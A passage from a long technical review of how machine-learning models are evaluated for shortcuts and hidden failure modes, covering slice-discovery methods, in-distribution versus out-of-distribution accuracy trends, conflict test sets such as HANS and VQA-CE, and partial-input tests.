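where $u_k$ measures how reliably the predictor works and $\Delta_k$ is the gap in the model's performance across that attribute. An attribute gets a high weight only if CAPRA can estimate it well and the model's accuracy depends on it.

On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups agreed with the true groups for the most important attribute in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for a method that clusters heatmaps of what influenced the model. On skin lesions, the figures were 82 and 28 per cent. On chest X-rays, the heatmap method did better, with 84 per cent against CAPRA's 71. For the retina photographs, records for about 5 per cent of the images were enough to get most of the benefit.

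Li and colleagues then supplied the groups to five repair methods on each of three datasets. Worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, and class-averaged accuracy improved in 11. The worst result came from Deep Feature Reweighting on chest X-rays, which had been the best method on that dataset. Its class-averaged accuracy fell from 89.5 to 81.0 per cent, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7 to 74.5 per cent.

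Errors in the predicted attributes blur the gaps, as impure clusters do. Suppose a model is right on 60 per cent of poor-quality images and 90 per cent of the rest. If 70 per cent of the images that CAPRA places in the "poor" group belong there, the group will score about

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 90\% = 69\%.$$

CAPRA also can't find a group that nobody has thought of, because every attribute has to appear in the small set of records. It would have exposed the chest drains only if someone had already listed "drain" as an attribute.

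### What a badly scored cluster can mean

Suppose a program finds and accurately describes a cluster of X-rays on which a model is right 60 per cent of the time. The images may be hard for anyone to read. Their labels may be wrong, in which case the model could be more accurate than its score suggests. Such images may be too rare in the training data for the model to have learned them. Or they may lack a cue that the model relies on elsewhere. The program reports an error rate and perhaps a phrase describing the cluster, and both can be the same whichever cause is responsible. Three of these causes were planted in the tests of Domino, and its output doesn't distinguish between them.

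The right response depends on the cause of the group's high error. More training examples help if the group is rare, and correcting the labels helps if they are wrong. Training for the worst group can increase errors when the labels are wrong, because it pushes the model to reproduce the mistakes. Sohoni and colleagues separate out inherent hardness, their term for the error that even the best possible model would make on the worst group, and that retraining therefore cannot remove.

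Some causes are fairly easy to test. A second expert can relabel a sample of the cluster, which shows whether the labels are poor and how often experts disagree about such images. If the model relies on a cue, it should miss cases where the cue is absent and raise false alarms where the cue is present without the disease. Faint or ambiguous images don't explain false alarms that occur mainly when a drain is visible.

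Newer methods try to include some checks on the groups they find. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers models that locate objects in images, tests each suspected pattern as a statistical hypothesis. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) plants a correlation, a rare group and noisy labels in separate chest X-ray models to see how the method handles each. *CB-SLICE* (2026) examines whether a cluster's keywords explain the cause of the errors as well as describe the images.

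*UNBOX* (2026) looks for cues using only a model's output probabilities. Retraining a classifier with the groups it found on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the groups captured the background. Waterbirds is an easy case, though, because researchers already know that the background is the shortcut. *CASPER* (2026) applies the idea to choosing tests for systems built on language models.

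All these methods look for inputs on which the model does badly, so they can miss a shortcut that gives right answers. Clusters of similar-looking images need not be regimes. Grouping inputs by the model's internal computation is a separate technique.

An evaluator can learn from clusters with high scores too. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, GEORGE separated the benign lesions into those photographed with a brightly coloured patch and those without. The patches appeared in 48 per cent of the benign images and made them very easy to classify. In 70 per cent of runs, GEORGE also isolated a cluster in which at least 77 per cent of the lesions had needed a biopsy, so doctors had found these hard too. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images, and 0.875 when the only benign lesions included were the biopsied ones. A list of the worst clusters would have included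 the biopsied lesions but not the patched images, which were inflating the overall score.

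## Comparing models on data from new sources

Researchers searching for failing subgroups usually examine one model at a time. To compare many models for robustness, they more often score each one twice: on held-out data from the source it learned from, and on data from a new source, such as another hospital. Each model becomes a point on a graph, with its accuracy on familiar data on one axis and its accuracy on new data on the other. (Papers call these in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, or ID and OOD.)

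### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues ran this test in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a rising line, so a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on data from the new source well, even when accuracy on the new data was much lower.

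The line is straightest after a probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 97.7 per cent into about 2. On this scale, a straight line fitted the accuracies of 1,060 models that classify small photographs with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, the $R^2$ was 0.984. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

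Miller and colleagues prove that such a line appears in a simplified case. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. At the new source, the centres' distance from the origin is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the clouds' original spread $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and the centres also shift by $\beta$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

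$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a model that scores 80 per cent on familiar data scores about 72 per cent on new data, and one that scores 95 per cent scores about 88.

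The theorem assumes that the shift is in a random direction. When the data has many dimensions, such a shift hardly affects whatever the classifier relies on. If a shortcut cue reverses at the new source, the data shifts in a direction the classifier has learned to use, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction.

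Many researchers nevertheless took the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. They reasoned that if models gained accuracy on familiar data by exploiting cues that fail elsewhere, the models that were more accurate on that data would do worse on new data, and the line would slope down. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested 172 pairs of datasets and found that the two accuracies tend to rise together, though the relationship varied between datasets. They reported no trade-off in which "more accurate models would overfit to spurious features that do not generalize".

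### Models missing from the graph

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test how well models detect tumours in images from a new hospital. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on images from familiar sources scored anywhere from 50 per cent, the level of random guessing, to 95 per cent on images from the new hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined this case more closely using ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each network ten times and scored each version after each of ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on data from the new hospital. The differences in accuracy on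 familiar data were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These layers covered a wider range of accuracy on familiar data. As that accuracy increased, accuracy on data from the new hospital rose up to a point, then fell.

The inverse pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one graph. The points then formed a vertical band, as in Wenzel and colleagues' study. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Developers who keep only the versions with the highest accuracy on familiar data discard the ones that would reveal the trade-off. Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets and found inverse patterns to some extent in four, including Waterbirds.

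The choice of models can also create a negative correlation. In *BenchScope* (2026), scores on two language-model benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of −0.64 across 188 selected models, but the correlation was positive across all 4,576 models.

### Selecting inputs that reverse the trend

The average over a new source can hide a trade-off even when the collection of models is broad. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) scored networks on individual images during training and selected 1,000 images on which the networks tended to get worse. As accuracy on the standard test set rose from 60 to 80 per cent, accuracy on these images fell by nearly 20 points. Networks first trained on a larger dataset improved on these images as their standard test accuracy rose.

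Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a search method called OODSelect. It needs a table recording which models got which new-source examples right. Let $a$ be the list of the models' familiar accuracies, and $b(s)$ the list of their accuracies on a selected subset, both after the probit transform. The selection $s$ has an entry of 1 for each chosen example and 0 for each of the others. For a subset of fixed size $S$, OODSelect looks for

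$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(a,\ b(s)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S.$$

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds the penalty $\lambda\,(S - \sum_j s_j)^2$ to keep the total near $S$, and adjusts the values by gradient descent.

The search has so much freedom that it could fit chance patterns in the models' errors. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models, up to 4,200 for one dataset, into three groups. They use 60 per cent to select examples, 20 per cent to choose between versions of the selection, and the last 20 per cent to compute the reported correlations. A chance pattern in the first group should not recur in the last.

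The chest X-ray models learned to detect any abnormality using images from four collections, and a fifth collection served as the new source. The correlation between familiar and new-source accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 new X-rays but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. The paper's detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14. For Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 across all 6,122 photographs from a new location but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000.

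For each dataset, the table uses detailed results from Salaudeen and colleagues to show the largest subset they count as reversed, meaning one with a correlation of about −0.3 or below. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| New-source data | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
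|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (abusive or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
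| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with rank correlations, which is true for the X-rays and comments. But the rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and for PACS, so a minority of unusual models probably causes the reversal there. On the 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, the rank correlation is only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. The X-rays are the strongest case, since both correlations stay at −0.9 or below for subsets of 5,000 to 45,000 images.

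Salaudeen and colleagues say in the published abstract that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of example. The wording in an earlier version was "often an artifact". The weaker, published wording fits the table better.

### Reversed order and low accuracy

A negative correlation means that models with higher familiar accuracy do worse on the subset than models with lower familiar accuracy. They may still do well on it. Suppose a subset contains 77 per cent of the new data, and the models range between these two:

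| | Selected subset (77%) | Rest (23%) | All new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest on familiar data | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| Strongest on familiar data | 81% | 80% | 81% |

If the other models fall evenly between them, the correlation on the subset is close to −1, even though the strongest model loses only 3 points there and is about as accurate on the subset as on the rest. The overall trend is positive because accuracy on the remaining quarter of the data improves by 30 points. In the real data, some models were near or below chance on the Terra Incognita subset, while every model was above chance on the Camelyon17 subsets.

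The university's press account blurs this distinction. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the largest reversed subsets for PACS and for the chest X-rays. But a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation between models, so the best model on familiar data may be far from the worst on such a subset. The statement is roughly right for subsets of up to about 56 per cent of the X-rays. On a subset of 40,000 images, the rank correlation was −0.98, which means the order of the models was almost completely reversed.

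"Worst" here still means worse than the other models. Jarvis goes further and says that the method finds examples that the most accurate models got wrong, and that hospitals can use it to identify subsets on which a model performs poorly. But OODSelect chooses examples by the correlation alone, so a hospital has to measure its model's accuracy on a subset to know whether the model fails there.

### Other causes of a reversal

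Wrong labels can also reverse the trend. If a photograph of a cat has the label "dog", a better model is more likely to answer "cat", which counts as an error. Kaplun and colleagues warn that accuracy on mislabelled examples naturally correlates negatively with overall accuracy, so they kept only images whose labels matched those given by a separate, stronger model.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same effect to find faulty test questions. If one underlying ability determines how well models do on a benchmark, models that get one question right should be at least as likely as others to get any other question right. The method flags questions that break this rule as suspect. On nine benchmarks, human reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84 per cent of the flagged questions. Truong and colleagues add that sound questions can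 also break the rule if they require different skills.

A correct label may be only one of several reasonable answers. Kaplun and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a football. Only the stronger models recognise the ball, which makes them less likely to answer "Dalmatian", so their accuracy on this photograph falls even though they are not using a shortcut.

Salaudeen and colleagues try to rule out general difficulty, including wrong labels, as the explanation by comparing their subsets with the examples that models most often misclassify. Among the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was zero. This is weak evidence, because if every model gets nearly every image wrong, the models hardly differ in accuracy and there is little to correlate. The correlation is also not always near zero for such sets. It was −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified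 X-rays. The comparison is more convincing for larger sets. With 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.26 for the most misclassified, 0.85 for a random selection, and −0.99 for the OODSelect subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues also scored vision-language models, which answer from a written description of the categories without training on the task. For these models, accuracy on familiar data correlated positively with accuracy on the selected examples in all five image datasets, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because both sets of images may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data. But it is some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause, since wrong labels should penalize better models of any kind.

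The reversal doesn't seem to come from more accurate models reporting abnormalities more readily. That would make them worse on healthy patients, so the subset would contain an excess of healthy patients, but their share was 39 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in the full set. Unusual-looking images don't explain the reversal either, because choosing the images least like the training data often gave positive correlations. The reversal in the X-rays weakened but remained when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different families of network design.

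A shortcut is therefore a plausible explanation for the X-rays, but the study doesn't identify the cue. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, so the method evidently keeps finding the same kinds of image. In the patient records, the subsets differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of support devices, and the share of images with a less common type of pleural finding (the pleura is the lining around the lungs) rose from 61 to 68 per cent. Support devices could be a cue, as chest drains were for collapsed lungs. A pleural abnormality is part of what the model should detect, so its frequency does little to identify the misleading cue.

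For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest. The suggestions included "motion blur" for the wildlife photographs and the less helpful "x-ray or radiographic" for the everyday ones. The researchers found the descriptions inconsistent and note that people may be unable to see some cues. To show that a particular cue causes the errors, researchers would have to change it and see whether the models' answers change.

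### Shortcuts that also work at the new source

Testing a model on data from a new source can't reveal a shortcut that also works on that data. Salaudeen and colleagues give the link between occupation and gender as an example of a cue that may hold across many datasets and still harm the people it doesn't fit.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this for question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. Earlier research had found several shortcuts for this task, such as choosing a phrase near words from the question, or any name of the right type. The researchers took models trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions, and measured how far each model's accuracy dropped on questions that a given shortcut couldn't answer. They ranked the models by their average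 reliance on five shortcuts, and then by their accuracy on five other collections that researchers use as new-source tests.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models and 0 when they agree on only half of the pairs.

| Collection used as the test | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) | Drop in accuracy without shortcuts after training on it |
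|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (familiar data) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions ranked only about 55 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as their reliance on shortcuts did ($\tau$ = 0.09), compared with about 85 per cent for accuracy on ordinary held-out SQuAD questions. Using more new sources didn't always help, since average accuracy over the new collections agreed less well with shortcut reliance than accuracy on TriviaQA alone. Even when a collection's ranking agreed well overall, its top model could be a poor choice. A developer who chose the best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could get one that relied on shortcuts 23 per cent more than the most robust model did.

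The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each collection and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. Every model relied on them to some extent, and the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA did so about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. The shortcuts that models learn from SQuAD therefore also work in the collections that researchers use to test for them.

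This doesn't fully explain which collections make good tests, because TriviaQA was among the worst to train on and the best to test with. The two poorest tests have unusual formats, with markers between parts of the text or references within it. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that scores on them mostly reflect how well a model handles the format. Their comparison covers only known shortcuts, so TriviaQA's high agreement doesn't show that it would expose an unknown one.

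## Sorting inputs by whether a shortcut gives the answer

Data from a new source exposes a shortcut only if it happens to include inputs on which the shortcut fails. An evaluator who can write the suspected shortcut as a rule can instead apply it to every test input and sort the inputs by whether the rule's answer matches the label.

### Which mechanisms could have produced the answer

Suppose a model that answers questions about photographs has learned to say "tennis" whenever the question contains the words "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. Unlike this shortcut, the intended mechanism needs the whole question and a photograph that shows what the question is about. A mechanism is *eligible* on an input if the input contains everything the mechanism needs to produce an answer, whether or not the model uses that mechanism.

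For each input, the evaluator asks whether the intended mechanism can run, whether the shortcut can run, and whether their answers agree. The table applies when the labels are correct, so that the intended mechanism gives the labelled answer whenever it works properly.

| Intended mechanism | Shortcut | Example | If the model is right | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can run | Gives the same answer (aligned) | A tennis match | Either mechanism could be responsible | It followed neither mechanism correctly |
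| Can run | Gives a different answer (conflict) | A racket in front, and a question about the football pitch behind | The shortcut did not decide the answer | The shortcut is a suspect, especially if the model said "tennis" |
| Can run | Cannot run | A football match with no racket in sight | It probably used the intended mechanism, or a cue nobody has listed | This shortcut is not to blame |
| Cannot run | Can run | A photograph so blurred that only the racket is recognisable | It used the shortcut or another cue, or guessed | It did not follow the shortcut, unless it said "tennis" |
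| Cannot run | Cannot run | No photograph at all | It guessed, or used another cue | Nothing can be concluded |

Researchers have no settled names for these groups. Conflict inputs are also called "counterexamples", "bias-conflicting" samples or the "hard" split. "Shortcut-free" is ambiguous, because it can mean that the shortcut gives a wrong answer or that it gives none. A model that relies on the shortcut will fail in the first case but may do well in the second by using something else.

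Sorting by a visible attribute, such as whether the photograph contains a racket, gives different groups. The racket group would include tennis matches, the football pitch, and every question about the colour of a player's shirt, to which the rule doesn't apply. A model could always follow the rule and still score well on that group. In the cow and camel example, too, neither distance nor background alone isolated the failures. Crossing an attribute with the label, as in Waterbirds, does separate aligned from conflict inputs, but only when the cue is always present in one form or the other.

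Like the aligned/conflict distinction, these cells are the same for every model, so they are not regimes. But they limit where a regime can occur, since no model can use the racket rule on a photograph without a racket. It is often harder to check whether an input contains what the intended mechanism needs than whether it contains what the shortcut needs. The tests below mostly assume that the intended mechanism has what it needs, or deliberately prevent that mechanism from running.

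### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote their conflict inputs to order. They studied MultiNLI's task, natural language inference, and suspected that models answer "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) by one of three heuristics:

- *Lexical overlap*: all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
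- *Subsequence*: the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- *Constituent*: the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it.

An ordinary test could hardly detect reliance on the overlap heuristic. Among MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the heuristic gives the right answer on 2,158 and a wrong one on 261. If the test set has similar proportions, a model that got every such exception wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. A model may also learn little from the 261 exceptions in training. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could handle these with another shortcut based on negation.

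The test set, called HANS, has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, and the heuristic gives the right answer on only five of them. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without using the first sentence of the pair. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each grammatical construction the templates required. No pair for a broad heuristic also fitted a narrower one.

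They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best language models. The table gives their accuracy in per cent and lists the HANS figures in the order overlap, subsequence, constituent.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
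| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

BERT answered systematically, but its six scores average 55 per cent, close to what guessing would give on a two-way choice. ESIM scores 10 points higher than SPINN on MultiNLI but lower on all three kinds of conflict pair.

To check whether the conflict pairs are just harder, McCoy and colleagues tested people on a sample of HANS. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76 per cent, well below the 92 per cent that similar workers had scored on MultiNLI, so the sentences are harder to judge. But the workers did about equally well where the answer was "entailment" (75 per cent) and where it wasn't (77 per cent), and three linguists averaged 97 per cent. Difficulty for people therefore doesn't explain a drop from 98 per cent to 16 per cent.

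But HANS can't distinguish a model that uses the heuristics from one that answers "entailment" for any short, simple sentences about doctors and actors. The heuristics apply to every pair in HANS and always give "entailment", so both models would get the same scores. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need similar sentences with little word overlap, where the heuristics don't apply.

BERT's errors were also uneven. It was right on about half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not entail "The senators ran". It was never right when the second sentence was instead the main clause, "The professors recommended the doctor". On overlap pairs, it scored 39 per cent when the first sentence joined two people with "and", but zero when the second sentence swapped subject and object. The heuristics therefore describe BERT's behaviour more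 closely on some templates than on others.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8 per cent of its original size, raised BERT's accuracy to 100 per cent on every part of HANS. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the improvement generalised by leaving some templates out of the added pairs. BERT did well on several of the missing templates. But when the heuristic failed on every passive sentence added, BERT scored zero on passives that did entail the second sentence. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive means "not entailment".

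### Mining rules from the training data

McCoy and colleagues had to think of their heuristics first. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, had a program propose the rules. They worked with VQA v2, a collection of about 1.1 million questions about photographs, and the racket rule is one that their program found. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Turn each training example into a list of items: the words in the question, the objects that a detector recognises in the photograph, and the answer.
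2. Find all combinations of items, including an answer, that occur together in at least about eight examples.
3. Turn each combination into a rule. The words and objects become the condition, and the answer becomes the rule's output.
4. Compute the rule's confidence, the share of training examples meeting the condition that have that answer, and discard rules below 30 per cent.
5. If several rules have the same condition, keep the most confident. Drop a rule if a simpler one gives the same answer with more confidence.

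About 1.12 million rules remained, roughly 90 per cent of which combine words and objects. The racket rule matches 667 training questions and is right on 98 per cent of them. On the validation questions, which the program had not mined for rules, it matches 291 and is right on 99 per cent, leaving three conflict inputs.

Dancette and colleagues then applied the rules to all 214,354 validation questions. They called a question "easy" if at least one matching rule gave the right answer, which was true of 147,681. They called it a counterexample if every matching rule gave a wrong answer, which was true of 63,298. They left out the remaining 3,375, which no rule matched.

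The definition of an easy question is the looser of the two. A question may match a dozen rules with different outputs, and it counts as easy if just one of them is right. Dancette and colleagues combined the rules into a classifier by letting matching rules vote in proportion to their confidence, and it scored only 61.1 per cent on the easy questions. A model that used the strongest rules would therefore get many of these questions wrong. The counterexamples are the cleaner group, and the benchmark, VQA-CE, is named after them.

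| Accuracy (%) | All | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules | 42.3 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Network that sees only the question | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
| UpDown | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 77.7 | 32.9 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 |

UpDown and BLOCK both use detected objects, but BLOCK combines them with the question in a more elaborate way. BLOCK scores slightly higher overall, but all of that advantage comes from the easy questions, and it scores a point lower on the counterexamples. With 63,298 questions, a one-point difference is too large to be due to the choice of questions, though retraining either model could shift its score. ViLBERT, which was first trained on a separate collection of captioned images, improved on both groups.

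Methods for reducing shortcuts did little to raise scores on the counterexamples. Researchers had developed most of these methods on VQA-CP, a rearrangement of the same data in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. One combination of methods raised UpDown's score on VQA-CP from 39.7 to about 59 per cent. The same combination raised its score on the counterexamples by less than half a point and lowered its score on the easy questions by nearly 15 points.

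Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a separate test set for each of nine kinds of cue, such as question type, a keyword, an object, or a combination of these. For each kind, they grouped questions that share a cue (all those containing "banana", for instance), kept the groups in which a few answers dominate, and tested models on the questions with rare answers. A method that did well on VQA-CP improved results on only a few of the nine sets. A conflict set tests for the shortcut it was designed to expose, so a model that scores well on it may still rely on others.

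### Which wrong answer the model gives

UpDown scored 43 points lower on counterexamples than on easy questions, but not all of that gap comes from shortcuts. The most common answers to the easy questions are "yes" and "no", which a model has a fair chance of guessing. Those answers are less common among the counterexamples, which also tend to be about unusual scenes. Even a model that used no shortcuts would probably score lower on the counterexamples.

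Wrong labels add to the gap. Suppose a rule gives the right answer on 900 of 1,000 inputs with two possible answers, and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong at random. Then 45 of the 900 aligned inputs look like conflicts, and they join the 95 real conflicts that have correct labels. Nearly a third of the apparent conflict set is mislabelled, compared with 5 per cent of all the data, and a model that answers those 45 inputs correctly will be marked wrong on them.

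It is more informative to look at which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose two models each get 34 of 100 counterexamples right. If the first gives the rule's answer in 60 of its 66 errors and the second in only 5, the first probably follows the rule and the second is probably just struggling. (HANS doesn't allow this comparison. With two possible answers, any wrong answer is the heuristic's answer.)

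For each rule, Dancette and colleagues measured how often a model gave the rule's answer on all the validation questions that met the rule's condition. They list eleven rules for which UpDown and ViLBERT both did so every time. One of these rules gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and a skateboard is visible. It applies to 31 questions and is wrong on four, and both models also answered "skateboarding" on those four. Going by the published percentages, the eleven rules together apply to 142 questions and are wrong on about 25.

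I find this more convincing than the 43-point gap, but the sample is small, and Dancette and colleagues chose these rules from more than a million because the agreement was so high. Some agreement would also arise without the rule, since a person who misread a question about the background might well say "tennis" on seeing a racket.

### Hiding part of the input

An evaluator can also run a partial-input test, which removes the part of the input that the intended mechanism needs and measures how much the model still gets right. For questions about images, the test usually removes the image and keeps the question and any answer options. The original VQA benchmark, the predecessor of VQA v2, reported scores for models that saw only the question. Researchers later gave natural language inference classifiers only the second sentence of each pair, and the classifiers still did much better than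 always choosing the most common label.

Current models still answer many visual questions correctly without seeing the image. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models on 960 visual questions. Their accuracy ranged from 57 to 94 per cent with the image and from 49 to 60 per cent without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4 to 54.3 per cent. *HumanVQA* then repeated its main analysis using only the questions that each model had missed without the image, which is a way of sorting questions by whether a shortcut gives the answer.

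Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran the test on 18 widely used benchmarks. They gave five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of 23,250 questions and sampled eight answers per question from each model. Accuracy without the image was 66.7 per cent on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU, which has university-level problems. They discarded 40.7 per cent of the questions because the models answered them correctly more than half the time without the image, or more than 80 per cent of the time for yes-or-no questions.

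A model given only the text of a question can answer correctly by using general knowledge or patterns in the benchmark itself, a distinction Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) make in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. It can estimate the height of a refrigerator because most refrigerators are of similar height. It can also learn that the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, is "2". In CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that ask about them.

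To measure the second source, they trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been tested. Compared with the same model's score before this training, its score rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, but fell by 0.7 on MMMU. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3 per cent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so GPT-4o's success there must come mostly from knowledge.

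When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the templates used for VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with the visual input and by 18.8 without it. A developer who trained on similar data and saw only the first figure would think that the model had become much better at judging space. A low text-only score before training does not rule out the possibility that a model will learn to answer without the visual input. The untrained text model had scored 25.5 per cent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about what guessing would give.

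Some benchmarks require the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing it lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 points on the basic version of each question. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 at least once but only four every time. If each attempt at those tasks had a 50% chance of passing, the model should have passed about ten of the 67 all three times, so there is little sign of a usable cue. One task was to name the process that had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing. The model correctly suggested a flood, then described uprooted trees that it could not have seen.

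Evaluators can remove the question instead. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish-language benchmark, includes a version that keeps the image and answer options but drops the question, because earlier research found that language models can often pick the right option from the options alone.

All these results are better evidence about the questions than about the models, because a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. Failure to answer correctly without the image can also mislead, since some models refuse to answer when the image is missing, and Brown and colleagues counted refusals as errors. A test that hides the image also can't detect a shortcut that uses the image. The skateboard rule, for example, needs both the words and the skateboard, and a network given only the question never answered "skateboarding" on those 31 questions.

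### Style against substance in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. In public collections of such pairs, people preferred the longer response 56 to 63 per cent of the time, so length is a weak cue to preference, and reward models tend to give it too much weight.

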